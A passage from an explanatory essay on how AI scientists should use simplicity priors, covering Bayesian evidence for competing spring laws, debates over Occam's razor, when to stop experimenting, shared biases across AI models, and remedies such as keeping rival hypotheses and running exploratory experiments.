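| 2 mm | 26 | 63 |
| 1 mm | 7 | 16 |
| 0.5 mm | 2 | 4 |

These are averages, and after 26 measurements with errors of 2 millimetres, the odds would still favour the shorter law about half the time. If the extra term had an adjustable coefficient, its Occam factor would raise the number of measurements from 26 to about 40.

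Enough data can also overcome the prior odds against a much longer law. Twenty extra symbols put those odds at about 10¹⁴ to 1, but 258 measurements with errors of 2 millimetres would offset them.

Where the physicist measures matters even more. Suppose the extra term grows as the cube of the load. At half the load, the two laws' predictions differ by only an eighth of a millimetre, and reaching even odds takes about 1,650 measurements. At twice the load, they differ by 8 millimetres, and a single measurement provides 8 nats of evidence, more than enough to overturn the prior.

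### Do AI scientists need strong priors?

*From Observation to Insight* argues that a machine needs strong priors to choose among equations that fit the same data. The machine needs them even before that, to decide which quantities to use to describe the world, because infinitely many choices fit its observations equally well. The essay points out that successful programs for finding equations all penalise complexity in some form, but acknowledges that they have mostly rediscovered known laws of isolated physical systems. Those laws are compact, so the successes can't show that the same penalty would help where the laws are more complex.

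*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) argues against a universal preference for simplicity. It distinguishes models that are inflexible, and so make narrow predictions, from models with few components. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions.

Dubova and colleagues also describe cases in which adding parameters eventually improves prediction. In one example, the data came from a cubic curve plus noise. A polynomial of degree 20 predicted badly, but one of degree 1,000 did about as well as a cubic. A preference for simplicity is still needed, because a polynomial of degree 1,000 can pass through the points in countless ways, and the fitting procedure happened to select a smooth one. They also say it remains unclear how well such models work in entirely new settings.

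In *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* (2026), the philosopher Eric Winsberg gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins without any simple theory of how they fold. Newton could ignore the atoms in a planet, but a protein's shape depends on many small forces that all matter at once. AlphaFold is strong evidence that a good predictor needn't be simple, but it isn't evidence that the basic laws are complicated. The atoms in a protein obey quantum mechanics, whose equations are short, though their consequences are hard to work out.

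Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee explanation. According to *From Observation to Insight*, some large models of gene activity have learned which genes tend to be active together, but not which genes control which others. Such models don't yet outperform simpler methods at predicting what happens when someone alters a gene.

A simple model can also explain badly. If it leaves out a relevant cause, it can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Dubova and colleagues cite an analysis of the prices of LEGO sets and the minimum ages printed on their boxes. Sets for older children appear to cost more, less or the same, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces.

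Dubova and colleagues suggest starting with a complex model and then compressing it. In several studies, this gave better simple models than fitting simple ones directly. Psychologists did something similar with about 40 million moral judgements, using a complex model to find what their simpler theories had missed. The approach is promising where data are plentiful. But as Shalyt and colleagues point out, the deepest advances in physics often began with little data, which leaves a complex model little to learn from.

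### Searching, believing and stopping

An AI scientist can use simplicity to decide what to try first, what to believe, and when to stop experimenting. The evidence supports some of these uses much more strongly than others.

Trying simple formulas first has the best support. There are fewer of them, so a program can check them quickly, and Kelly's theorem gives another reason to start with them, provided that hidden effects eventually show up. A program can also learn which formulas to try first. *Distilling Wikipedia mathematical knowledge into neural network models* (2021) describes a prior trained on formulas from Wikipedia, which helped a program find the right expression more often and in fewer steps. Starting with the wrong formulas usually only wastes time, because later data can correct the mistake.

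Even so, a search shouldn't consider only short formulas. Cranmer designed PySR to keep roughly equal numbers of formulas at each length, because a search can otherwise settle too early on the wrong form and make only small changes to it. One of the physicists Riesch interviewed had the same worry about Occam's razor.

Using simplicity to judge how likely a formula is to be true has weaker support, but some penalty on length is unavoidable. As Guimerà and Sales-Pardo point out, long formulas vastly outnumber short ones, so giving every formula the same prior amounts to assuming that the law is probably long. With five kinds of symbol, a penalty of log 5 per symbol roughly cancels this imbalance without implying that the true law is short. The simpler theory won 7 of the 18 historical contests, which doesn't justify a much heavier penalty.

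Simplicity is a poor reason to stop experimenting. Kelly's argument for the simplest answer works only if physicists keep looking, because otherwise they may never find a small correction. A simple formula's fit to existing data is also weak evidence that it holds under conditions nobody has tested. Newton's law fitted the planets very well for more than a century before astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit deviated from its predictions.

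It makes more sense to stop when no affordable experiment could change the choice between the remaining candidate laws. Noise in the data can also set a limit. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo describe a level above which no program can identify the true law from a given number of observations. More computing won't help then, but more data or a better instrument might.

Shalyt and colleagues ask when scientists should stop looking for a simple law. They note that there may be no formula for protein folding, or people may have missed it. Nobody has a general test for telling these cases apart.

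### Many copies with one bias

A human physicist with a bad prior has colleagues with different priors. If each of 50 physicists independently has a 5% chance of suspecting an unseen particle, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will. If 50 copies of a program all reason alike, the chance that any of them will is still only 5%, and their agreement adds no evidence.

Different AI models may not be very independent either. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, gave 12 leading models published papers and asked for new hypotheses extending the work. For materials science papers, answers from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models, rather than all ten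 from one model, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. Some similarity is inevitable when every answer is about the same paper, and the experiment didn't test whether the models share a preference for simplicity. But the results suggest that consulting several models is a weak protection against a shared bias.

Published science is one likely source of such a bias. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a crystal produce a pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. The theory assumed that a crystal's structure repeats regularly, and this one's didn't. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model trained on the literature of the time would probably have rejected the observation. Many chemists and physicists rejected it too, but Shechtman persisted and won a Nobel Prize 29 years later.

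Shalyt and colleagues describe a test that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed for this problem. Researchers would train a system only on what physicists knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity. This would also be a good test of a simplicity prior, because a system that strongly preferred fewer functions might stop at Nordström's theory.

An AI scientist may also lack an effective critic. Many systems include a second AI that criticises the first one's ideas, but Bisht and colleagues argue that such a critic mostly reorders ideas the underlying model has already produced. They cite a study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases. Proof-checking software can catch a mathematical error within seconds, but a laboratory test can take months, and someone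 still has to interpret the result. King, who is optimistic about AI scientists, lists the automation of error among their dangers.

### Keeping rivals and looking for surprises

One remedy is to keep several hypotheses and combine their predictions, weighted by probability. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo find that when noise is high enough to make the true law hard to identify, very different formulas often score almost equally well, so reporting only the best-scoring one would hide the others. Climate scientists already combine forecasts from dozens of models. But averaging can't correct a bias that all the hypotheses share, as Desmond and his colleagues found with simulated galaxies.

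Another remedy is to repeat the analysis with different priors. With 26 measurements of the spring, the average evidence makes the two laws about equally probable. Removing the prior's penalty for length gives odds of about 25 to 1 for the longer law, and doubling it gives 25 to 1 for the shorter one, so there are too few data to decide between them. With 100 measurements, the odds favor the longer law by at least 400 to 1 under all three priors.

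Xiao and colleagues ran a test of this kind by telling their program that the bacteria grew best at 15°C instead of 37°C, and in acidic rather than neutral conditions. The program did about as well as it did with no rules, because the data could still outweigh the wrong ones. In another test, its accuracy hardly changed when they cut the data from 50% to 5% of the original amount. They explain that accuracy held up because the rules were by then determining most of the answer. Such stability would be a bad sign if the rules were wrong.

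The most useful remedy is to choose experiments that could reveal a mistake. King's robot scientist Adam, which studied yeast genes, kept several competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, and revised their probabilities after each result. This method works well if one of the hypotheses is true.

Targeted experiments can mislead if every hypothesis under consideration is incomplete. Dubova and colleagues describe a simulation of scientists whose models all left out part of the truth. Those who chose experiments at random learned better models than those who chose them using their current models. Random experiments would be wasteful at a particle collider, but an AI scientist could reserve some of its experiments for conditions that none of its hypotheses would lead it to test, such as much heavier loads on a spring.

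An AI system could also run checks that don't depend on having thought of the right answer. A coefficient that drifts over time or a total that doesn't add up may point to something unseen. For example, energy seemed to be missing from beta decay years before anyone thought of the neutrino.
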